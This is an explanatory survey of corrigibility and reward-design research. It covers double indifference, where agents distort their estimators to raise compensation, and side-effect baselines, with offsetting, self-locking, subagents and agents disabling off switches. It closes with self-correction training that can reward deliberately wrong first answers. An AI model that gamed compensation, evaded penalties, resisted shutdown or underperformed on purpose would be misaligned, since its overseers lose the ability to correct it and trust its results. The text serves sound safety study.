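In a third test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it do a real task, and aborted the task if the simulated agent exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 runs, evolution strategies produced an agent that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning and the safer Sarsa tried to exploit it in both, so the supervisor stopped them every time. Both earned less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because they made the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

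## An agent that changes its own forecasts to raise its compensation

An agent's compensation for a change of goal depends on its own *estimator*, the part that computes its probabilities and expected values. If the agent can alter the estimator before the change, it can raise its compensation by making the old goal look more valuable or the new one less valuable.

In *Double Corrigibility*, Armstrong (2016) described this weakness and proposed a second correction, applied when the agent changes its estimator. *Double indifference is better indifference* revised and replaced that post. In the comments, Armstrong remarked that a real agent's estimator will only be an approximation, so the agent could conceivably change it.

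### A coin toss and two goals

*Example of double indifference*, a follow-up post from 2017, works through a case with a coin. The numbers below are reconstructed by following the post's argument step by step, and some may differ from the originals.

An agent has a goal, u, whose value is 1 if a coin lands heads. Before the toss, its designers will replace u with v, whose value is 1 if the coin lands tails. The agent uses estimator A, which assigns heads a probability of 1/2. Before its goal changes, it can switch to estimator B, which assigns heads a probability of 1.

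The compensation is the forecast for u minus the forecast for v, which is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0 under A and 1 − 0 = 1 under B. The agent still uses A when it decides whether to switch, so it expects a reward of 1/2 from v either way. Including compensation, it expects a total of 1/2 + 0 = 1/2 if it keeps A and 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 if it switches to B. It therefore expects to gain by switching, even though B is wrong about the coin according to A, because B would then determine the compensation.

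An agent also uses its estimator for later decisions, so a bad one should reduce its later rewards. The example tests this with a side bet that the agent can take after the change of goal. The bet costs 1 and pays 3 if the coin lands tails, whichever goal the agent has. By A's estimate, the bet is worth −1 + 3/2 = 1/2, so an agent with A takes it. An agent with B expects to lose 1 and refuses. Keeping A is now worth 1 in total, but switching to B is still worth 3/2.

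Higher stakes would not solve the problem. If the bet cost 3 and paid 9, keeping A would be worth 2, more than the 3/2 from switching to B. But the agent could choose a milder distortion, such as an estimator that gives heads a probability of 0.66. The agent would still take the bet, which looks profitable as long as the probability of heads is below 2/3, and its compensation would be 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32, for a total of 2.32. Armstrong expected that the agent wouldn't ruin an estimator it will need later, but could distort it slightly.

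### A correction for changing the estimator

When an agent changes its estimator, the correction should cancel only the part of the difference in what it expects to earn that comes through the compensation. *Double indifference is better indifference* rejects compensating the agent for the whole difference, as with a change of goal, because the agent would then have no reason to adopt a more accurate estimator.

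The agent therefore receives a second correction when it changes its estimator. This correction equals the current estimator's value for the compensation minus the value the new estimator will compute. For a switch from A to B, it is 0 − 1 = −1.

| What the agent expects, by A's estimate | Keeps A | Switches to B |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss under the new goal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Side bet | 0.5 | 0 |
| Compensation for the change of goal | 0 | 1 |
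| Total without the second correction | 1 | 1.5 |
| Correction for the change of estimator | 0 | −1 |
| Total with the second correction | 1 | 0.5 |

Switching to B now loses 0.5, the amount the agent gives up by refusing a good bet. Without the bet, both choices would be worth 0.5, and the agent would be indifferent between them because it would have no decisions left to make. It is also indifferent between A and the estimator that gives heads 0.66, since both lead to the same decisions.

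A little algebra shows why this works in general. Write E(u) and E(v) for A's forecasts of what each goal would pay an agent that uses B from now on, and C for the compensation that B will compute. After a switch to B, the agent expects

E(v) + C + [E(u) − E(v) − C] = E(u)

The term in square brackets is the second correction. Everything that depends on B's forecasts cancels, and so does the new goal. Only A's estimate of how well B would serve the old goal remains, so the agent chooses estimators as if its goal would never change. Armstrong calls the combination *double indifference*, because the agent is indifferent both to the change of goal and to its estimator's effect on the compensation.

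The original correction in *Double Corrigibility* was slightly different: the compensation the agent expects if it keeps its estimator, minus the compensation it expects if it changes its estimator. This also gives −1 in the coin example, but it is wrong when a new estimator actually serves the two goals differently.

Suppose an agent's present estimator would earn it 2 under either its present goal, u, or its next goal, v. Another estimator, S, is slightly worse at the tasks that matter under u and better at those that matter under v, so it would earn 1.9 under u and 3 under v. Both estimators give these figures. With S, the compensation is 1.9 − 3 = −1.1, and the original correction is 0 − (−1.1) = 1.1. Switching to S is therefore worth 3 − 1.1 + 1.1 = 3, compared with 2 for staying, so the agent adopts an estimator that is worse for its present goal because it will be useful for the next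 one. The revised correction is zero, because both estimators give the same compensation for an agent that uses S. Switching is then worth 3 − 1.1 = 1.9, so the agent keeps its present estimator.

### Changing to a better estimator

The second correction should also allow the agent to improve its estimator. Estimator G examines the coin before the bet and then forecasts either heads or tails with certainty. By A's estimate, G always forecasts tails when the coin will land tails, but also forecasts tails one time in five when it will land heads. G should therefore forecast heads 40% of the time and tails 60%.

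An agent with G takes the bet only when it forecasts tails. By A's estimate, it wins 2 half the time and loses 1 a tenth of the time, so it gains 0.9 on average. An agent that keeps A always takes the bet and gains only 0.5 on average. G is the better estimator, even though it underestimates heads.

The compensation under G is 1 when G forecasts heads and −1 when G forecasts tails, which averages 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The compensation should be 0 by A's assessment, so the correction for switching from A to G is 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2. In total, switching is worth 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, compared with 1 for keeping A.

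The correction can determine whether the agent accepts a better estimator, as in *Example of double indifference*. If G mistook two in five heads for tails, its average gain from the bet would be 0.8, still more than A's. But its compensation would average −0.4, so without the second correction, switching to G would be worth only 0.9, and the agent would keep the worse estimator to avoid the low compensation. With the correction, switching is worth 1.3, so the agent switches.

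### A detour that collects a correction

An agent can also exploit this correction for improvement. Suppose the agent starts with the first version of G, which gives heads a probability of 0.4 before it has studied the coin. The agent could keep G, or it could switch to A, knowing that with A it will want to switch back to G before it has any decisions to make.

When the agent leaves G, it receives no correction. It will be using G again by the time its goal changes, so G's estimate of the compensation and G's forecast of the actual compensation are both −0.2. When the agent switches back from A to G, it receives the 0.2 calculated above. At the moment of the goal change, it has the same estimator, forecasts and compensation as if it had never left G, so switching away and back has earned it a net 0.2.

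The agent switches to A only to position itself for the correction it gets for returning to G. If there is time, it can repeat the round trip and earn 0.2 on each one, much as the office robot did by spilling and cleaning.

The repair is to make each correction also subtract all the later corrections that the agent expects after the change of estimator. The full rule for a change of estimator is

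correction = compensation as assessed now − compensation expected later − later corrections expected

All three terms come from the estimator the agent has just before it changes. No corrections for changing the estimator follow the return from A to G, so the amount for that step is still 0.2. For the departure from G, the rule now gives −0.2 − (−0.2) − 0.2 = −0.2, which cancels the later gain of 0.2.

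| | Keeps G | Detour, simple rule | Detour, full rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for leaving G | none | 0 | −0.2 |
| Correction for returning to G | none | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average compensation for the change of goal | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Sum | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

Each correction under this rule depends only on later corrections, so the definition isn't circular. The designers can calculate the last correction and work backwards from it. With two round trips, the four corrections are −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.2, and the agent again gains nothing.

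### Whether a third layer is needed

A commenter on *Example of double indifference* suggested that the second correction might create a new exploit, and need a third correction to protect it, when one estimator's expectation of another's estimate differs from that estimate. Armstrong replied that the construction doesn't assume the two are equal, and that everything would be much simpler if they were.

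The full rule gives a reason to think that two layers are enough. After the agent changes its estimator, it expects to receive the correction for that change, the later compensation and all the later corrections. By the rule's definition, the first correction subtracts terms that cancel the later compensation and corrections. The sum is the compensation as the current estimator assesses it, however many more times the agent changes its estimator and however odd the later estimators are. A longer series of changes therefore has the same expected result as a short one.

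This argument only covers changes that trigger the correction. In the coin example, an agent that could switch to B unnoticed would gain 0.5. *Double Corrigibility* also accounts for actions that change the estimator as a side effect. It multiplies the correction for each possible change by the probability that the action will cause that change, and adds the results to the value of the action. The designers would have to detect when the estimator had changed, which is hard if it shifts a little with every new experience.

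Armstrong also points out that the correction removes only the advantages that the agent can work out with its current estimator. An agent that starts with B receives a compensation of 1, with no correction because it has never changed its estimator. It also has no incentive to change to A, since by B's estimate an agent with A would take a losing bet.

### When one layer is enough

The second correction is unnecessary for some agents. *Double indifference is better indifference* calls a series of estimators *sequentially unbiased* if each one expects the estimates of its successors to equal its own on average. In symbols, for every quantity X and every estimator i that comes before an estimator j,

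EᵢEⱼX = EᵢX

Here EᵢX is the value that estimator i gives to X, and EᵢEⱼX is the value that i expects j to give it. Estimator B fails the test because A estimates the probability of heads at 1/2 but expects B to estimate it at 1. G also fails, because A expects G's estimate to average 0.4.

An estimator can pass the test and still be much better informed. Suppose G misread one in ten of the coins that would land heads and one in ten of those that would land tails. It would then forecast heads half the time, and its compensation would average zero. The agent would gain 0.85 on average from the bet and expect 1.35 in total, so it would switch from A to G to make better decisions, without any second correction.

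The proof for the general case starts with an agent that can change its estimator once before a single change of goal. The new estimator will compute the compensation as its forecast for u minus its forecast for v. If the series is unbiased, the expected value of each new forecast under the current estimator equals the current forecast. The expected compensation therefore equals the compensation computed with the current estimator, and the second correction is zero. The same argument then applies to the previous change of estimator, where the later correction is already known to be zero, and so on back to the start. Because the formulas are linear, the result extends to several changes of goal if the sums converge.

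The condition has the same form as the *law of iterated expectations*, a standard result in probability theory. If someone updates their beliefs correctly on new evidence, their present estimate equals the average of their possible future estimates, each weighted by its probability. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a murder mystery. A reasoner who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them of Miss Scarlet's guilt already believes today that she is guilty. Suppose instead that they think she is guilty with probability 0.6, and that they have an even chance of finding a letter. If finding it would raise the probability to 0.9, then not finding it must lower the probability to 0.3.

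An agent that changes its estimates only by learning from evidence in this way can't expect to raise its compensation. It can choose to look for a letter but not what the letter contains. Switching to B is different because no evidence about the coin prompts the change.

Armstrong compared the condition to one for agents that learn their values from people. The undecided agent in the cake example knew that asking would raise its probability for "cake" from one half to 1, the same kind of predictable shift as from A to B.

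Armstrong and O'Rourke set this problem aside in their later paper on indifference by assuming that the agent knows and uses the true model of the world. With a single fixed model, the law of iterated expectations holds. But they also require the correction to use the agent's model, so if that model is wrong, the compensation depends on something the agent may be able to change.

### Agents that learn by thinking

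A real agent also changes its estimates by thinking longer. It may have all the evidence it needs to answer a mathematical question but not have finished the calculation. The usual law doesn't cover this because standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues study *logical inductors*, programs that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and refine them over time. They treat the probabilities as prices in a betting market. Roughly, a program is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits against it. They prove that such a program exists and that, in the long run, its current probability for a statement approaches its expectation of its future probability. They extend the second result to expected values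 of other quantities.

This comes close to sequential unbiasedness for an agent that doesn't know everything that follows from its beliefs. But the result holds only in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how quickly it takes effect are poor, so an agent could still have predictable errors when its goal changes. The theorem also covers only the program's own future beliefs, so it gives no protection if the agent replaces the program with something like B.

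An unbiased estimator can also be inaccurate. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could satisfy the averaging condition for a statement while expecting its future beliefs about it to be exactly wrong. In the coin example, an estimator that always forecast the opposite of the actual result would still forecast heads half the time, so its compensation would average zero. The agent would take the bet only when the coin was going to land heads, and would lose 0.5 on average. Since the compensation would not offset this loss from bad decisions, the loss would be enough to deter the agent from adopting this estimator.

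### Forecasting one's own forecasts

Double indifference requires an estimator to make sensible forecasts about itself and its possible replacements. To calculate the correction for switching from estimator A to estimator G, the agent has to use A to predict what G will compute. *Example of double indifference* simplifies this step by ignoring self-referential statements, which it calls illegitimate in general.

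Such statements can be paradoxical. An example is "tomorrow at noon the agent will give this sentence a probability below 1/2". If the agent is confident at noon that the sentence is true, then it is false, and if the agent is confident that it is false, then it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's probabilities for a series of such sentences approach the threshold of 1/2. They also show that the inductor learns to describe its own current probabilities accurately, with an error that shrinks over time. An estimator can therefore reason about itself without contradiction, at least in the long run and with unlimited time to compute, since logical inductors use computing resources inefficiently.

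The corrections must also add up to a finite amount. *Double Corrigibility* observes that the compensation will often do so because its terms telescope, leaving only the forecasts for the first and last goals. The revised post says that the sums in its full rule converge if the goals have bounded payoffs and the agent's goal and estimator can change only finitely many times. It leaves other cases for later.

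An endless task has no last correction from which to start the calculation, but a simple bound shows one case in which the rule still works. Suppose there is one correction per step, and that each would be at most K in size before subtracting the later ones. With a discount factor of γ, all the later steps together have a weight of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ). This is less than 1 if γ is below 1/2, and the corrections then have a bounded solution, with none larger than K(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ). At γ = 0.4, the limit is 3K. This argument gives no limit when γ is 1/2 or above, and an agent that plans far ahead needs a γ well above 1/2. The corrections might still be finite in that range, but showing this would take a different proof.

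### Replies and later proposals

Some of the replies questioned whether this kind of repair was the right approach. In the comments on Armstrong's first post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano ranked it "at best plan C". Plan A was an agent that accepts correction because it is uncertain about human values and about its own reasoning. Plan B was an agent that satisfies people's short-term preferences, including the preference that it follow instructions. Christiano accepted that existing versions of plan A didn't quite work, but expected plan B to be the most robust in practice. Armstrong answered that people will have less need to modify an agent's goals in this way as their understanding improves.

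Another commenter argued that an agent should seek corrections, since they contain information about what people want. Armstrong objected that such an agent has to judge for itself what the human input ought to be, at least where it can influence that input. Compensation lets actual human input decide in many cases, and it is most useful when other parts of the design may be flawed.

A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation, objected to how *Double Corrigibility* used the word "corrigibility". The commenter wrote that the word referred to the broad problem of building systems that reason without incentives to deceive or manipulate people, and that compensation was only one attempt to solve it, called utility indifference. Armstrong agreed to adopt that usage.

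*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, posted later in May 2016, raised difficulties with the first layer that the second doesn't address. Under one version of indifference, the agent plans only for the rare cases in which chance, rather than a person, determines whether the button goes down, so it has strange beliefs about how the button's state relates to people's intentions. For instance, people who press the button and find that it doesn't move might resort to bombs. The post considers telling them not to, but calls this fix brittle and unrealistic.

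Armstrong later tried to avoid these problems by correcting the agent's beliefs about its goal. *The best value indifference method so far* considers an agent learning from people which of several rewards is the right one. Before each action, the method calculates how far the action would shift the agent's beliefs on average, then subtracts that shift from the agent's beliefs afterwards.

Suppose an agent gives reward R a probability of 0.5, and a person's answer will move this to 0.8 or 0.2. By pressuring the person, the agent can raise the chance of the answer that leads to 0.8 from 50% to 70%. Its average belief afterwards would then be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, which is 0.12 higher than before. The method subtracts 0.12 from both outcomes, so the agent ends up at 0.68 or 0.08, which again average 0.5. The agent can still learn from the answer, but it can't raise its average probability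 for R by influencing the person. When the subtraction would produce a probability below 0 or above 1, the method uses the closest set of valid probabilities that average to the original probability.

This also protects against an agent that ties its goal to an unlikely event. Suppose the agent arranges to have reward R if it wins a lottery, at odds of a million to one, and a different reward if it loses. When it loses, the method leaves it with an almost even mixture of the two rewards, so it can't act as if it had a large chance of winning.

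The method has a drawback when the agent has influenced people anyway. In the example above, a person's answer that should have raised the agent's probability of R to 0.8 leaves it at 0.68. *The best value indifference method so far* acknowledges that such differences can accumulate until the agent no longer follows exactly the reward people want. The method also calculates the average shift with a fixed model of the world, so it doesn't address an agent that can replace the model.

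## Side-effect penalties whose point of comparison moves at each step

A robot that carries a box across a room may break a vase if nobody has told it to avoid vases. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone, so some researchers add a general penalty for *side effects*, meaning changes to the environment that the task doesn't require. Like the compensation for a change of goal, this penalty depends on what would have happened otherwise, and an agent can sometimes influence that comparison.

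Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe the penalty as a distance between the actual state and a *baseline*, the state that serves as the point of comparison. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × distance(actual state, baseline)

The factor β sets how heavily side effects count. It should be large enough that the robot walks round the vase, but small enough that a cooking robot still breaks eggs to make an omelette.

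### Three baselines and a vase

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*. It works well if only the agent's actions change the environment. But suppose the agent works in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten, the restaurant can't return to its starting state, so the agent is penalized for a change it didn't cause. It can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

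The *inaction baseline* is the state the environment would now be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats in that version of events too, so the agent has no reason to touch the dish. This baseline causes a different problem when the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so a saved vase counts as a side effect for as long as it stays intact. After collecting the reward, the agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

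*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a third baseline, *stepwise inaction*, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. At every step, the comparison starts from the agent's actual situation, so the agent is penalized for each change only once, when it makes the change.

In Krakovna and colleagues' version of the task, the agent receives a reward of 50 for saving the vase, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose the agent saves the vase on the first step and receives a penalty of 1 per step for each departure from the baseline.

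| What the agent does after saving the vase | Total with the inaction baseline | Total with the stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it off the belt | 30 | 49 |
| Puts it back on the next step | about 49 | 48 |

With the inaction baseline, the agent receives the penalty for saving the vase 20 times unless it puts the vase back. Putting the vase back doesn't help with the stepwise baseline, because the agent has already received the full penalty for saving it and would receive another for this second change.

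### What the agents did in the grids

The penalty also needs a measure of distance. *Unreachability* measures how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline. It can't distinguish small damage from large, because it takes its maximum value of 1 as soon as the baseline is out of reach. *Relative reachability* measures how much harder each state has become for the agent to reach, averaged across all possible states. If a room has two vases, there are four possible states. An agent that breaks one vase can no longer reach two of them, so its penalty is 1/2 (without discounting). Breaking both raises the penalty to 3/4.

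Turner and colleagues' measure, *attainable utility*, uses a set of auxiliary goals that the agent isn't trying to achieve. For each goal, it penalizes any increase or decrease in the best return the agent could get by pursuing that goal.

Krakovna and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with every combination of baseline and measure. With relative reachability or attainable utility, the results mostly followed the baseline:

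| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the dish off the belt | Saves the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Usually saves the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish alone | Saves the vase |

There were exceptions. Unreachability with the starting state didn't lead to interference, because the starting state was out of reach whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum. With the inaction baseline, some undiscounted versions that counted only losses didn't lead to offsetting. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so those versions didn't penalize it and the agent had nothing to offset. In a third grid, where the agent could push a box into a corner, unreachability failed and the other two measures succeeded whichever of the three baselines was used.

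Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility in five grids, with randomly generated auxiliary goals. Their planning agent, which used the stepwise baseline and a perfect model of the next nine steps, behaved well in all five. When they changed the baseline to inaction and kept everything else the same, the agent put the vase back. With the starting state as the baseline, it blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone, and it disabled its own off switch.

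An agent without the nine-step model also disabled the off switch, because a comparison over a single step misses delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which gives a reward of 1 per step, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. With Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever has a return of 250. But an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so disabling it now appears to change the attainable return by only 1. An *inaction rollout* fixes this by simulating the action followed by several steps of doing nothing, and comparing the result with doing nothing throughout. The agent is still running at the end of the first simulation but off at the end of the second, so the penalty is large.

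### The open door

Rollouts penalize the agent for a delayed effect when it sets that effect in motion, but give it no reason to prevent the effect afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. One step later, the door will stay open and the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gets no further penalty for leaving the door open and can't reduce its penalty by closing it.

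Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but a useful one. Opening the door was only a way to get to the shop, whereas the purpose of taking the vase off the belt was to keep it intact. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds. The 2020 paper therefore recommends returning to the inaction baseline and using the task reward to protect the task's results. Instead of giving a single reward of 50, the designer could give a reward of 2 for every step the vase is off the belt. An agent that leaves it there earns 20 × (2 − 1) = 20 after penalties, while one that puts it back after a step earns about 1. The reward at each step has to exceed the penalty, or the agent will still put the vase back.

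Krakovna and colleagues tested the inaction baseline in 2020 with a reward for keeping future tasks possible. Without a baseline, a neural-network version of the agent interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode on average. With a baseline that left out tasks that would have become impossible anyway, the average fell to 0.05. But they didn't test in any of the grids whether the agent would undo its own task, so the results don't show how well the state-based reward prevents offsetting.

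Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections to that reward. A reward high enough to stop offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage in order to reach the rewarded states. Some tasks have no finished state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is complete has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved and that the field needs a new baseline.

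Inaction can also be a poor point of comparison. An agent driving on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### A robot that locks out a direction it will never take

Stuart Armstrong's *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) follows up an earlier argument that agents with the stepwise baseline are dynamically inconsistent. In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward of r the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty uses attainable utility with a single auxiliary goal, which gives p for standing on a red button. The penalty tracks only how soon the robot could press the red button, which it isn't trying to do.

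From n steps away, the best return the robot could get from the red button is pγⁿ. A move that changes the distance from n to m therefore costs p|γⁿ − γᵐ|, because doing nothing would have left the distance at n. The robot starts 7 steps from the red button and can take two routes to the blue one:

- The short route takes 8 steps. It passes within 3 steps of the red button and ends 7 steps from it. The penalties on the way in telescope to p(γ³ − γ⁷), and those on the way out come to the same amount, for a total of 2p(γ³ − γ⁷).
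- The long route takes 46 steps. It leads the robot up to 30 steps away from the red button before bringing it back to 7, for a total penalty of 2p(γ⁷ − γ³⁰).

Now suppose the robot can lock itself out of moving south for the next n turns, without using up a turn. The short route never goes south, but the red button lies three squares south of the route's midpoint. A locked robot would need n + 3 turns to press the red button, because it would have to walk to the midpoint, wait for the lock to expire and then take three steps south. Setting the lock therefore incurs a penalty of p(γ⁷ − γⁿ⁺³). The robot can then walk along the short route without further penalty, because how soon it could press the red button now depends only on the lock's timer, which runs down just as fast if the robot stands still.

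The table uses r = 100, p = 20 and a discount factor of 0.8. As in Armstrong's calculation, the reward is discounted for any delay in receiving it, but the penalties are not discounted for delay.

| What the robot does | Discounted reward | Total penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the short route | 16.8 | 12.1 | 4.7 |
| Takes the long route | 0.003 | 8.3 | −8.3 |
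| Locks out south for 31 turns, then takes the short route | 16.8 | 4.2 | 12.6 |
| Locks out south for 12 turns, then takes the short route | 16.8 | 3.5 | 13.3 |

Armstrong's lock lasts more than 30 turns, and such a long lock beats the plain short route only if the discount factor is below roughly 0.9. But a lock of 12 turns is enough for the whole trip, and the penalty it saves is

2p(γ³ − γ⁷) − p(γ⁷ − γ¹⁵) = pγ³(1 − γ⁴)²(2 + γ⁴)

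This is positive for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so the robot always gains by setting the shorter lock before it takes the short route.

Setting the lock is positioning, because its only benefit is a smaller penalty later. The robot gives up the option of going south because the penalty depends on everything it *could* do, and with fewer options, walking past the red button changes less. People usually restrict their future choices to guard against temptation, as when someone who keeps failing to save asks an employer to pay part of their salary into a pension. The robot, though, isn't tempted to go south with or without the lock.

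The robot's preference for the lock also lets somebody else take reward from it. Suppose the robot can't lock itself, but the owner of the building will lock it for a fee. The robot would pay up to 13.3 − 4.7 = 8.6. If the fee is 8, the robot accepts, because it ends up with 5.3 instead of 4.7. It then takes the same eight steps to the same button as it would have taken anyway, and the designer gets 8.8 points of task reward instead of 16.8. The owner can charge the fee each time the robot makes the trip. Alex had the same problem when paying three dollars to end up with the same computer.

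### Why a different baseline doesn't help

Armstrong shows that the other two baselines can create the same motive. In this example, both compare the robot's situation with one in which it stays where it started, 7 steps from the red button. The penalty at each step is p|γ⁷ − γᵐ|, where m is the robot's current distance from the red button in steps. With the numbers above, the penalties on the short route add up to 20.9, more than the blue button is worth, so the robot would stay put. If it could first ensure that it would always need exactly 7 turns to reach the red button, it would incur no penalty and collect the full 16.8.

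The follow-up post considers whether the problem comes from resetting the baseline at every step or from making the penalty depend on the best the agent could do with its available actions. Armstrong concludes that the second is the cause. Even with a stepwise baseline, a penalty that depends only on the current and previous states, such as a penalty for each vase that breaks, is just another reward, and the agent can't reduce it by giving up options.

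The drawback is that designers have to specify which features of the world matter. Measures like relative reachability and attainable utility were meant to spare them that work, and both depend on what the agent could do.

Using the inaction baseline and penalizing only lost abilities would also remove the motive in this example. On the short route, the robot is never more than 7 steps from the red button, so it never loses any ability to reach the button and has no penalty to avoid. But Turner and colleagues had tested relative reachability with this combination, and the agent put the vase back on the belt and disabled its off switch. Avoiding shutdown preserves an agent's abilities, so a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage it.

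Armstrong adds that the distinction between states and actions is partly a matter of notation. A designer could describe the lock as part of the state, so that a locked robot still has a "south" action but the action does nothing. The penalty would then be an ordinary function of the state, and the robot would count as consistent under the formal definition, but it would still set the lock. One reply to the original argument made a similar point and attributed the problem to the penalty itself, which shouldn't depend on whether the robot has restricted its own actions. According to another reply, self-restriction can be desirable, such as when an agent gains a narrow ability that it needs for its task instead of more general power.

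### Who calculates the penalty

In the comments on *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, sudhanshu_kasewa questioned whether a robot could restrict its actions without penalty, in a way the designers' model of its actions had missed. If it could, both the model and the reward would be faulty.

The same commenter pointed out that the trick depends on who calculates the penalty. An outside evaluator could calculate it as if the robot were never locked, and the lock would then not reduce the penalty. If the robot calculates its own penalty, it can probably find more direct ways to cheat. The lock helps the robot only if an outside evaluator learns of it and leaves the blocked actions out of the calculation.

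But a robot that can tell the evaluator about a lock may also be able to promise that it will always follow whichever policy achieves its goal with the smallest penalty. If the evaluator believed the promise, it would leave out every action with a high penalty, and the robot would escape the penalty without a physical lock. An evaluator that ignores all restrictions avoids this, but the penalty is supposed to register changes in what the agent can do, including being switched off. Turner and colleagues' agent left its off switch alone because the penalty registered shutdown as such a change.

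An agent can also avoid the penalty by building a second agent to help it. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent receives no penalty for a step in which it does nothing. Once the helper exists, the agent can do nothing while the helper makes whatever changes the task requires, because those changes would have happened at that step anyway. One proposed fix is to choose auxiliary goals that penalize building the helper. Armstrong, commenting on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, replied that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which may be impossible to give. The penalty for building the helper would also have to exceed all the penalties the agent would otherwise receive, since it receives none afterwards.

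Researchers have continued to use inaction as the point of comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline because, as Turner and colleagues had argued, it penalizes each effect only once and does not penalize inaction. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still describes inaction as a common baseline for side effects. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the attainable utility penalty to language-model agents, comparing each proposed action with a cautious default.

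## Language models paid for improving on their first answer

A side-effect penalty compares the agent's situation with a baseline that the agent can sometimes influence. Developers have used a similar comparison to train language models, the programs behind chatbots, to correct their own mistakes. The model answers a question twice and earns a bonus if the second answer is better. The first answer is the baseline, so the model can lower the baseline by answering badly the first time.

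Developers introduced the bonus because language models are poor at revising. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They then told the model that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error, without revealing whether the solution was right. The model solved 52.6% of the problems at the first attempt and 41.4% at the second, because it fixed 23 wrong answers but changed 79 right answers to wrong ones.

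### Why models learn to repeat themselves

Kumar and colleagues first trained the model to imitate examples of revision. When the examples were the model's own successful repairs, the model spoiled far more answers than it fixed, and its accuracy fell from 55.4% on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second. When the examples paired a wrong answer with a separate right one, accuracy rose slightly between attempts, from 52.4% to 54.2%. The researchers then added examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model to keep right answers. It scored 55.0% on both attempts and didn't fix or spoil any answers.

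Part of the problem was that the examples contained the original model's mistakes, and a model makes different mistakes after training. The trained model became better at correcting the mistakes in the examples but worse at correcting its own. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on answers it has just written.

When Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward the model for a correct second answer, both answers improved but the gap between them didn't grow. The model soon stopped changing its answer in most cases. They call this *behaviour collapse*, and explain that the model can do equally well on the training problems by learning to repair its first answer or by learning to give its best answer straight away and then repeat it.

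Repeating is also much easier to learn. The untrained model spoiled more than three answers for each one it fixed, so copying its first answer unchanged would have raised its second score from 41.4% to 52.6%. To learn to revise, it would have had to go through a period in which most of its changes made its answers worse.

### A bonus for progress

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages. In the first, the model is rewarded for a correct second answer and penalized for changing how it writes first answers. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities for each piece of text move further from the original model's. Since the first answers can hardly improve, the model has to learn to revise them, rather than copy them, to earn more reward.

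The second stage removes this special penalty, leaving only a much weaker one against drifting from a reference model. Both answers now earn a reward of 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. The second answer also earns a bonus:

bonus = α × (second score − first score)

Here α is a positive number, which Kumar and colleagues recommend setting above 1. A revision earns α if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, loses α if it turns a right answer into a wrong one, and earns nothing if it doesn't change the score.

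### When a wrong first answer earns more

Write r₁ for the first score and r₂ for the second. The rewards for the whole exchange add up to

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

If α is greater than 1, a higher first score lowers the total. With α = 2, a model gets a total of 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, and 2 for two right answers.

Suppose the model can answer a question correctly at once and would then leave its answer alone, for a total of 2. If it gives a wrong answer on purpose and repairs it with probability q, it expects (1 + α)q. Failing on purpose is therefore the better policy whenever

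q > 2 / (1 + α)

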